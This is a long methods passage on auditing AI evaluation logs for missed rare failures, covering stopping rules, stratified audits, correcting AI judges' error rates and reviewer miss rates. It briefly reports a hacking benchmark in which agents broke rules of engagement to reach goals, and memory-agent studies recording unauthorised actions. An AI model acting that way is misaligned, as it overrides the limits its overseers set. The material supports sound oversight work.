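Many legal reviews have no fixed cutoff, so someone has to decide when to stop as software keeps re-ranking the documents people read. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show how a random sample can be used to choose a stopping point with a guaranteed recall.

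Before the review begins, a separate team labels a random sample from the whole collection and uses the relevant documents in it as a test set. The main reviewers then work through the collection in any order and stop once they have found a preset number of the test documents.

To show a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence, the test set must have at least 14 documents, and with exactly 14, the reviewers must find them all. If they had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, each test document would have less than an 80% chance of being among those found, so the chance of finding all 14 would be below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. With 13 test documents, that chance could be as high as 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit. Larger test sets let the reviewers miss some documents.

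| Test documents | Must find | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Reviewers who stop as soon as they have found 80% of the test set will, on average, have found less than 80% of all the relevant documents. This rule is simpler, and Lewis and colleagues report that practitioners widely use it. But it means checking the estimate after every batch and stopping the first time it reaches the target, which tends to happen when the estimate is higher than the true recall. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the bias with a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is a recall of 50%. With a sample of ten, reviewers who stop at the fifth test document will have reached an average recall of only 45%.

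Repeated elusion tests have the same problem. In a common procedure, reviewers work until they seem to be finished, draw a sample from the unread documents, and stop if it contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they add the sample to the classifier's training data, resume, and test again later. Suppose that 0.5% of the unread documents are relevant at every test, and that each test samples 600 of them. A single test then finds nothing relevant about 5% of the time, as intended. The chance that at least one test finds nothing relevant is 22% over five tests and 40% over ten.

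The rule from Lewis and colleagues avoids this because the required number of finds never changes. Reviewers can check their progress as often as they like and will still stop at the same document. For audits of a fixed pipeline, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly conclude that an evaluator cannot certify a classifier using labels that helped to improve it. If an audit turns up two failures and the evaluator adjusts the classifier to catch similar ones, the evaluator needs a fresh sample of the cases now left unreviewed, or a plan for repeated testing made in advance. Comparing several cutoffs requires fewer additional cases per cutoff than one might expect, provided the evaluator lists the cutoffs beforehand. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 clean cases for one cutoff, and 528 for each of ten cutoffs tested together.

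Using a smaller test set can increase the total work of a review. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 documents, with 100 different random samples for each size of test set. For one topic of medium rarity and difficulty, the longest review took 14 times as much work with 14 test documents as with 30. When reviewers must find every test document, a single one near the bottom of the ranking can force them to read most of the collection.

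The exception was an easy topic that covered only 0.24% of the documents. Finding each test document meant labelling about 410 others, so the smallest test set required the least labelling overall. Logs of rare AI failures have a similar prevalence. At the running example's prevalence of 0.63%, evaluators would need to read about 2,200 random transcripts to collect 14 failures before the review began.

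Estimating recall precisely requires far more labelling than certifying a minimum. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that a margin of error of five percentage points requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means labelling about 38,500 documents. The running example would require about 61,000 transcripts, well over half of the log.

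### How large an audit has to be

Chang and Zhang give a formula for the size of an audit that estimates the number missed to within a chosen margin. With a again standing for the pool's share of all cases, ε for the margin as a share of all cases and δ for the accepted chance of error, it is enough to audit

n = (1 − a)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of audits needed does not depend on how many AI judges the pipeline uses. In the paper's example of 1,000 submissions with 200 in the pool, the formula gives 473 audits to estimate the number of missed submissions to within 50 with 95% confidence, but an exact hypergeometric calculation shows that 192 are enough. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any failure rate but is loose, and which does not account for 192 being almost a quarter of the 800 submissions outside the pool.

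For rare failures, the formula can require more audits than there are transcripts. Estimating the missed failures in the running example to within 100 would take 1.8 million audits, but the remainder has only 99,000 transcripts. The number is so large because the formula has to cover the case where half the remainder are failures, which is when samples vary most. No one expects a failure rate that high in an evaluation log.

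Legal reviewers have also planned samples for the wrong case. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which they trace to the size needed to measure elusion to within two percentage points. In the running example, two percentage points of the remainder are nearly 2,000 transcripts, so the margin is useless when the pool has 300 failures. But if all 2,399 sampled transcripts were clean, the exact upper limit would be about 120 missed failures, which is quite informative. Evaluators should therefore plan an audit around the failure rate they expect and the recall they need to show.

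### The objection that audits find nothing

The main complaint about random audits is that they waste scarce reading time. If the pipeline in the running example missed 99 failures, an audit of 600 cases would find none of them 55% of the time. Those audits would have taken more than half as much effort as reviewing the whole pool, without finding a new failure.

Audits that find no errors are also easy to over-interpret. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review that used a language model to screen papers, checked 90 of the model's high-confidence rejections, found none relevant, and accepted the rest without further review. Zero in 90 is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.3%. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, checked 200 of the 980,323 records its pipeline had not kept and judged none eligible. The rule of three would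 allow more than 14,000 missed records, though it applies only roughly because the sample took equal numbers from each year. The survey sensibly reports the zero only as a result for the sample, not as an error rate for the whole population.

Webber points out that people who audit their own search and report only the estimate have a perverse incentive to draw a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss. Reporting the upper limit removes that incentive, since a smaller sample with no misses gives a higher limit.

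The upper limit is also the best answer to the complaint about wasted effort. Before any audit, we can guarantee a recall of only 0.3% from the verdicts in the running example. The table shows the recall we can guarantee with 95% confidence after audits of different sizes that find no failures.

| Transcripts audited, all clean | Most failures missed | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 982 | 23% |
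| 600 | 491 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 294 | 51% |
| 3,000 | 97 | 76% |
| 8,350 | 33 | 90% |

If a random audit of 600 unreviewed transcripts finds no failures, the guaranteed minimum recall rises from 0.3% to 38%. The result is also strong evidence against there being 990 missed failures, because with that many, only about one in 400 such audits would find none. Reading the next 600 transcripts in the classifier's ranking instead would barely raise the guaranteed minimum.

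The complaint has more force when the goal is high recall. Showing a recall of 90% requires a sample of 8,350 transcripts with no failures, more than eight times the size of the pool. Even if recall were 90%, a sample that large would usually contain a failure or two, so the audit would not show it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that better design can reduce the reading only so far. Their limit applies to any audit that is valid whatever the classifier has missed and that passes 95% of the time when the unread transcripts contain no failures. To rule out 34 or more missed failures in the running example, the auditor must read at least 2,600 unread transcripts on average when there are none to find, even if they choose each transcript based on the previous ones. Sampling high-scoring transcripts more heavily can give a more precise estimate, but only to the extent that the scores track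 the failures.

Evaluators can also check whether their conclusions would hold if the number of missed cases were at its upper limit. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review of automated software testing, audited 207 of the records that a model had excluded and found one mistake. That implied about nine missed records among the 1,860 it had not audited, with an upper limit of about 50. Since roughly half of the records that reach a full reading qualify, nine missed records would mean about four more studies. The review found that four more studies could overturn one narrow majority (42 of 83) but would not change its ranking of the main approaches if they resembled the studies already included. However, it checked this only for the estimate of nine. The upper limit of 50 would mean about 24 more studies, and a conclusion that still held with those added would be much safer.

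## Sampling more heavily where the classifier score is high

A uniform audit gives every unread transcript the same chance of selection, so auditors spend most of their time on transcripts that are very unlikely to be failures. An evaluator can sample high-scoring transcripts at a higher rate and correct for this when computing the estimate. The correction works no matter how bad the scores are, as long as every unread transcript has a known chance of selection above zero.

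### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

Suppose transcript i has a probability πᵢ of entering the audit. If it turns out to be a failure, the evaluator applies the inverse probability weighting introduced earlier and counts it as 1/πᵢ failures:

estimated missed failures = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum covers the audited transcripts, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from a 1952 paper.

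The estimator is unbiased because each failure in the remainder contributes 1/πᵢ if it is sampled, which happens with probability πᵢ, and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is 1. Summing over all M missed failures gives an expected total of M, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

The quality of the scores affects precision. If the evaluator selects each transcript independently, every failure in the remainder adds 1/πᵢ − 1 to the variance of the estimate, where πᵢ is its chance of selection. A failure with a one-in-13 chance adds 12, and one with a one-in-317 chance adds 316. Sampling by score therefore works well when most failures have fairly high scores, but a few with very low scores can undo the benefit.

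### Near misses and low scorers

The simplest version divides the remainder by score into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the evaluator in the running example separates the 4,000 transcripts just below the cutoff (the near misses) from the other 95,000 (the low scorers) and audits 300 from each group.

| Group | Transcripts | Audited | Weight of one failure | Failures found | Estimated missed |
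|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 4,000 | 300 | 13.3 | 15 | 200 |
| Low scorers | 95,000 | 300 | 317 | 0 | 0 |

For a group of N transcripts with n audited and a failure rate of p in the sample, the standard error of the estimated number missed is

N × √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) )

The estimate for the near misses has a standard error of about 48. If the 200 failures among them were the only ones missed, a uniform audit of 600 items would have found about one, and its estimate would have had a standard error of about 180.

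The result for the low scorers is much less informative. By the rule of three, finding zero failures in 300 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, or about 950 failures. Even if the near-miss estimate is exact, the pipeline could have missed anywhere from 200 to 1,150 failures, which puts its recall between 60% and 21%. Each audited low scorer represents about 317 low scorers, so finding a single failure among them would have raised the estimate of missed failures from 200 to 517 and lowered estimated recall from 60% to 37%.

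Moving audits from the near misses to the low scorers lowers the upper limit on failures among the low scorers but makes the near-miss estimate less precise. The table assumes a 5% failure rate among the near misses and no failures in the low-scoring sample.

| Near misses audited | Low scorers audited | Standard error, near misses | Upper limit, low scorers | Weight of one low-scoring failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
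| 500 | 100 | 36 | 2,850 | 950 |
| 300 | 300 | 48 | 950 | 317 |
| 100 | 500 | 86 | 570 | 190 |
| 24 | 576 | 177 | 495 | 165 |

The last row divides the audits in proportion to group size, as a uniform audit would on average. Compared with that, the equal split nearly doubles the upper limit for the low scorers, and it estimates the total more precisely only if the low scorers contain fewer than about 200 failures. Finding no failures in a sample of 300 low scorers does not establish that there are so few, because this would happen 53% of the time even if there were 200.

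### Dividing the audits between groups

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for dividing a sample between groups in 1934. It gives each group a share of the audits proportional to its size N multiplied by the standard deviation S of its verdicts:

audits in group h = total audits × N_h S_h / (sum of N S over all groups)

For yes-or-no verdicts, S is √(p(1 − p)), so a group where failures are extremely rare needs few audits for its size. The next table applies the rule to 600 audits, again with a 5% failure rate among the near misses.

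| Failure rate among low scorers | Failures there | Near misses to audit | Low scorers to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 287 | 313 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 135 | 465 |
| 1% | 950 | 51 | 549 |

The best division depends on the failure rate among the low scorers, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. A first round of audits may not reveal that rate, since a sample of 300 low scorers would probably contain no failures in any of the first three rows. If the evaluator then put the observed rate of zero into Neyman's formula, the low scorers would get no further audits. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which random variation in a small pilot made this kind of allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

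*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the equivalent rule for individual cases, which is to select each case with probability proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. When failures are rare, a transcript that is 100 times as likely as another to be a failure should therefore be only about ten times as likely to be selected. An evaluator who samples in direct proportion to the classifier's probabilities would audit too few low-scoring transcripts, even if every probability were correct.

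Another option is to estimate each group's variation from an AI judge's probabilities before any audit. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) did this on benchmarks, using a small model's uncertainty to decide how to test a larger one. The average squared error was about 84% of that from uniform sampling, compared with about 91% for equal and proportional division.

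The rule can also make the estimate much worse. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, to estimate how often the evidence supported the answer. Compared with proportional division, the rule reduced the squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. The automatic scores for that system's top group were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut the group's share from 25 labels to five. People found that the evidence supported only 77% of those answers. This result is a concern for evaluators looking for missed failures, because the rule removed audits from a group whose scores were too high.

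Proportional division is a safer default. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional division and 2.41 with Neyman's rule, even though they gave Neyman's rule the true variation in each group. GPT-5.5 got about one answer in five wrong, so the two best methods may not perform so similarly when failures are rare. Choi and colleagues also show that proportional division gives the best worst-case bound on error, while Neyman's rule gives the smallest variance. Evaluators who want to guarantee a minimum recall should therefore stay closer to proportional division than those who want the best single estimate.

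### Correcting the judge's own total

If an AI judge can read the whole remainder, an evaluator can start from the number of failures it reports and use the audit to correct that number. With ŷᵢ for the judge's verdict on transcript i, the difference estimator is

estimated missed failures = Σ ŷᵢ (whole remainder) + Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / πᵢ (audited transcripts)

The first sum is the judge's total. The second estimates the net error in that total by weighting each mistake found in the audit, counting missed failures as positive and false alarms as negative. The result is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method to machine learning under that name. In all its demonstrations on real tasks, the interval calculated from uncorrected predictions failed to contain the true value. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference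 Estimator* that the formula for estimating an average is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

Suppose the judge flags 240 of the near misses and none of the low scorers. Of the 300 near misses in the audit, it flagged 18, and people confirm 14 of them as failures. They also find one failure that the judge missed. The net correction in the sample is one missed failure minus four false alarms, or −3. Each audited near miss represents 13.3 near misses, so the full correction is −40. The corrected estimate is 240 − 40 = 200, the same as before, but its standard error falls from 48 to 29 because the variation now comes from the judge's five mistakes instead of the 15 failures.

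The judge doesn't help with the low-scoring items. It flagged none of them, the auditors found no failures among them, and the upper limit on failures there is still about 950. If the auditors had found one, the correction would have added 317 to the estimate, the same as without a judge.

The gain among the near misses depends on the judge's scores containing information that the groups do not already capture. Liu, Zou and colleagues used the same scores to form groups and to correct the estimate. After they divided the cases into ten groups by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%.

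*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines the correction with unequal sampling, labelling more of the cases where the model's predictions are uncertain. In experiments on opinion polls, census data and proteins, this method could use over 80% fewer labels than standard methods. These savings depend on the model's confident predictions being right, since people rarely check those cases.

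### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples by classifier score every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, February 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year by then. The paper defines prevalence as the share of all views that went to violating content, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

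Each item that users saw that day gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. In production, ν and γ are both 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its score. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero. Items without a score receive an imputed one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample.

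Pinterest draws the sample in a single pass through the data. For each item, the software picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. A language model that can process images then labels each sampled item, using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. People check some of these labels, because errors in them would bias the estimate even if the sampling were perfect. With p for an item's chance of selection on each draw, and y for its label, the estimate is

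prevalence = Σ (C × y / p) / Σ (C / p)

The number of views cancels out of C/p, because p is proportional to C. An item's influence on the estimate therefore depends only on its score s, and is proportional to 1/(s + ε). A violation with a score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

To detect unstable estimates, the dashboards show the effective sample size, which converts a sample with unequal weights a into an equivalent number of equally weighted cases:

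effective sample size = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

In the running example, the 600 audits split equally between the two groups have an effective sample size of about 325. The formula for effective sample size ignores where the failures are, so it can flag uneven weights but does not measure precision. Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in the sample and the width of the confidence interval, and checks whether a few heavily weighted violations dominate a day's estimate. When the estimate shifts enough to trigger an alert, the language model relabels the sample and experts review the most influential violations before anyone accepts the change as real.

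Using the risk scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Language-model labelling was about 15 times faster than human review and cost less than a tenth as much. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of a policy area's average. It keeps the prevalence of violations confidential.

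A revised version of the paper adds simulations with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% are violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising it to 4 made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few extreme weights dominated each estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels. Choosing γ by the number of violations found would therefore have produced the widest interval.

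Dobi and colleagues also simulated a classifier that gradually gets worse at recognising violations. The estimates stayed almost unbiased, but severe deterioration widened the interval by 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, and the problem was visible only in the falling number of violations in the sample. These results are encouraging about gradual decline, but the simulation gave all violations the same distribution of scores, so it did not test a distinct kind of violation that the classifier consistently scores near zero.

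### Failures that the classifier confidently ranks low

Suppose the low scorers in the running example contain 500 failures of a kind the classifier does not detect. About one in five samples of 300 low scorers would include none of them. The evaluator would then report 200 missed failures, with the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side running from about 105 to 295, although the true number is 700. The standard error would be about 48, compared with about 320 if the sample had included just one of the 500, so the interval is narrowest when the sample contains no sign of the problem.

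Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested three methods, including their own, that use a model's predictions to choose which cases to label. Their dataset had 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and their model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. When the methods could label 2.5% of the transactions, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63%, 65% and 82% of 1,000 repeated tests, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples with none of the 39 low-probability frauds led to underestimates of both the fraud rate and its standard error.

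The sampling rule probably contributed. Two of the three methods measured uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of fraud. This gives a transaction with p = 1% one fiftieth of the priority of one with p = 50%, whereas the square-root rule would give it about a fifth. Coverage was close to 95% on the seven other datasets, where the outcomes were less rare.

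Extreme weights cause a related problem when evaluators generate failures on purpose. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) altered a model to make its coding failures common, then weighted the failures by how likely the original model was to produce them. The resulting estimates were accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but were sometimes far off for longer functions, which could fail in several ways that the altered model did not always reproduce.

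One remedy is to set a minimum chance of selection. If every transcript has at least half the chance it would have in a uniform audit, no failure counts more than twice as much as it would there, and the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is at most about double that of a uniform audit. But half the audits then ignore the scores, so the evaluator loses some precision if the classifier turns out to be right. The equal split in the running example already has a minimum of about this size, since each low scorer has a 0.32% chance of selection, compared with 0.61% in a uniform audit. Pinterest's ε protects much less, because the value used in the simulations, one millionth, keeps the estimate unbiased but allows enormous weights.

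A floor limits the weights, but it doesn't ensure that the sample contains enough failures for a reliable interval. All three methods in the fraud test drew half their sampling probability from a uniform rule, and their intervals still failed. Even a purely uniform sample of that size would have contained only five or six frauds on average. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) adjust the mixture of uniform and score-based sampling according to how reliable the model's uncertainty estimates are, so that the result is never worse than uniform sampling. That reliability is hard to measure for rare failures, because the evaluator has very few examples of the classifier being confidently wrong.

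The other remedy is to reserve part of the budget for a uniform audit and analyse it separately, using the exact limits described in the previous section. If the evaluator reserved 300 of the 600 audits and found no failures in them, the upper limit would be 982 missed failures, whatever the classifier had overlooked. This is about twice the limit from a uniform audit of all 600 that found no failures, and only 300 audits remain for the near misses.

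Dividing the remainder into groups makes a separate sample less necessary, because every transcript in a group has the same chance of selection and the exact limits apply to each group. To get 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can calculate a 97.5% upper limit on the missed failures in each of the two groups and add them. For the equal split, the limits are about 320 failures among the near misses and 1,160 among the low scorers, a total of about 1,480, so the guaranteed recall is 17%. If the same 600 transcripts had been sampled uniformly from the whole remainder and one had been a failure, the upper limit would have been about 780 and the guaranteed recall 28%.

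## Errors made by human reviewers and AI judges

Reviewers make two kinds of error that the estimates so far ignore. A reviewer's *sensitivity*, r, is the chance that they recognise a real failure when reading it. Their *false positive rate*, f, is the chance that they call an ordinary transcript a failure. Many papers report specificity instead, which is 1 − f. Sensitivity is narrower than recall, because recall also depends on which transcripts reviewers read.

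When an AI judge reads the whole log, even a tiny false positive rate produces hundreds of false alarms. Human reviewers read far fewer transcripts and can recheck the few failures they report, so the failures they miss are a bigger problem than their false alarms.

### Correcting an AI judge's count

Suppose an AI judge flags a share p of the whole log. If θ is the prevalence, the flags consist of recognised failures and false alarms:

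p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge in the running example flags 900 of the 100,000 transcripts (0.9%), with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The corrected prevalence is (0.9% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), or about 0.5%, which is about 500 failures. People have already confirmed 300 in the pool, so about 200 are missing. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the false positive rate.

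| False positive rate | False alarms among the 900 flags | Estimated failures | Estimated missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 400 | 630 | 330 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 500 | 200 | 60% |
| 0.6% | 600 | 380 | 80 | 79% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate, f, moves the estimate by about 125 failures. An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity moves it less, to about 575 failures if sensitivity is 70% or about 450 if it is 90%. The false positive rate has a larger effect because it applies to some 99,500 ordinary transcripts, while sensitivity applies to only about 500 failures.

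*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's raw count is too high whenever the prevalence is below f / (f + 1 − r), in the notation used here. For this judge the threshold is 2.4%, so the raw count of 900 is far too high even though the judge misses one failure in five.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The evaluator has to estimate r and f from transcripts that people have labelled. With m₁ failures and m₀ ordinary transcripts in that calibration set, and n transcripts in the log, the formula from Lee and colleagues for the variance of the corrected prevalence becomes

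variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

With 100 failures and 2,000 ordinary transcripts, the standard error is about 200 failures, and the usual 95% interval is roughly 110 to 900. Uncertainty about f contributes 95% of the variance. Even this interval is optimistic, because ten false alarms in 2,000 transcripts are consistent with a false positive rate between 0.24% and 0.92%, and at the upper end the formula gives a negative number of failures.

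A calibration set may also contain no errors of one kind, which would make it look as if the judge never makes that error. Lee and colleagues prevent this by adding a few imaginary labels to each count. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Beta distribution with the Jeffreys prior for each rate, draws 200,000 sets of values and computes the correction for each set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws the error rates from binomial distributions centred on the observed ones. This worked because its classifier made three false alarms in 94 cases. If the classifier had made none, every redraw would also have contained none, and the interval would have ignored the uncertainty in f.

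Halving the standard error to 100 failures would take about 9,800 labelled non-failures instead of 2,000, which is why Dobi and colleagues size their validation sets by the number of non-failures. A plain random audit of the remainder would reach the same precision with about 1,900 transcripts if the remainder contained 200 failures. The correction therefore saves labour only if the evaluator can measure the error rates once and reuse them. For labels drawn from the log itself, the difference estimator described earlier is usually a better choice. According to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a refined version of that estimator more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

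### When the correction fails

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to a safety evaluation with 30 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent could reach its goal only by breaking the rules of the engagement. A script caught the runs in which the agent submitted the secret code, which proves a violation, and an AI judge read the rest. An expert then checked 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. Of the flagged runs, 36 were real violations, and none of the unflagged runs were. Weighted to match all the runs the judge read, these results give a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 9.5%.

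The judge flagged 49.2% of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs it read, and the correction lowers this to about 44%. It flagged 9.3% of the runs from a weaker model, Trinity. This is below the judge's 9.5% false positive rate, so the corrected figure is zero and all 16 flagged runs count as false alarms. That conclusion is too strong, because 9.5% is an average over eight models and Trinity's own rate may be lower. The estimate of perfect sensitivity is also uncertain. The 50 unflagged runs that were checked contained no violations, but all 882 could still contain about 50, which would put the judge's sensitivity near 82%.

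The formula fails when a detector flags nothing, because p is then zero and the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case for an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. But in a batch of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its rubric had no category for most of these bugs, and the gate did not use its scores.

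Very small calibration sets cause similar failures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for a film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Reusing a judge's error rates assumes that r and f are the same on the new transcripts. The mix of failures and ordinary cases can change without harm, as Lee and colleagues show. But r and f often differ between kinds of failure. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, the judge's false positive rate was 12% for breaches of confidentiality and 3% for unauthorised actions.

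Judges' error rates also differ between models and between short and long transcripts. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that the same judge's r − f was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with apparent confidence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest transcripts but only 18–48% among the longest. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that used a random human audit of each agent had a bias below 0.3 percentage points.

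Within one log, the same problem arises if the evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity on the 300 confirmed failures. These are the failures that the classifier ranked highest, and the judge probably detects them more easily than those in the remainder. If its sensitivity were 80% in the pool and 40% in the remainder, the same 900 flags would imply about 400 missed failures instead of 200.

### The low-prevalence effect

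People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated search of airport baggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were plainly visible. The comparison is imperfect because the setting changed as well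 as the prevalence, but radiologists would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they require more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts toward "absent", so the pooled estimate of the shift is probably too high. Lapses in attention also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses.

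In the running example, 30% of the pool are failures, while an audit that finds two failures in 600 items from the remainder suggests a rate of about 0.3% there. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of failures in the pool and 30% in the remainder, the radiologists' figures. The 300 confirmed failures then imply 341 actual failures in the pool, and the estimated number in the remainder rises from 330 to 471. Estimated recall falls from 48% to 37%. If reviewers missed 12% in both places, it would fall only to 42%.

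Transcript reviewers may not behave like radiologists. They judge meaning instead of searching an image, and nobody tells them after each transcript whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave such feedback. They also describe classification tasks without feedback in which people did the opposite, widening a category as its members became rarer. An auditor who has read hundreds of harmless transcripts might therefore start to call trivial shortcuts cheating. The safest course is to measure reviewers' errors on the remainder separately.

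### Mixing, double review and seeded positives

The easiest countermeasure is to shuffle the 600 audit transcripts into the 1,000 from the pool and hide the classifier's scores. About 19% of the combined set would be failures, and reviewers would not know which transcripts came from the group where failures are rare. Hiding the scores also stops them from influencing the verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which draws people towards agreeing with the judge.

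The evidence for mixing comes from image searches. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a later baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which 2% of 1,000 images contained a target. Inserting ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets and all with feedback, removed the extra misses but increased false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven countermeasures in that series that worked. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so shuffling the audit evenly into the pool should work better than reading the pool first and the audit second.

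In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that evenly scattered targets with feedback worked as well as a single burst. However, when people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because the failures in the pool are the kinds that the classifier recognises, and reading them may do little to help reviewers notice an unfamiliar kind in the remainder.

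Evidence on double review is mixed. If two reviewers each missed 30% of failures independently, both would miss only 9%. But Wolfe and colleagues found that when one reviewer missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite another experiment in which a second reviewer helped. Chen and Howe compared double review with single review plus many extra targets, at the same workload. Adding targets seemed to increase both hits and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in how well reviewers told targets from other images.

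Transcripts that an auditor calls failures are worth reading a second time, because one mistaken confirmation in an audit of 600 adds 165 failures to the estimate, and there may be only two or three such transcripts to recheck. Once rechecking brings the false positive rate close to zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction simplifies to dividing the confirmed count by the reviewers' sensitivity.

Evaluators can measure reviewers' sensitivity by hiding known failures, called seeded positives, among the transcripts. Airport scanners similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether the screener responds. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting known cases to audit radiologists. A small number of seeds gives only a rough estimate, since 15 misses in 50 are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 18% to 45%. Adding many more would make failures seem common,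 which might lead reviewers to catch more of them than they normally would.

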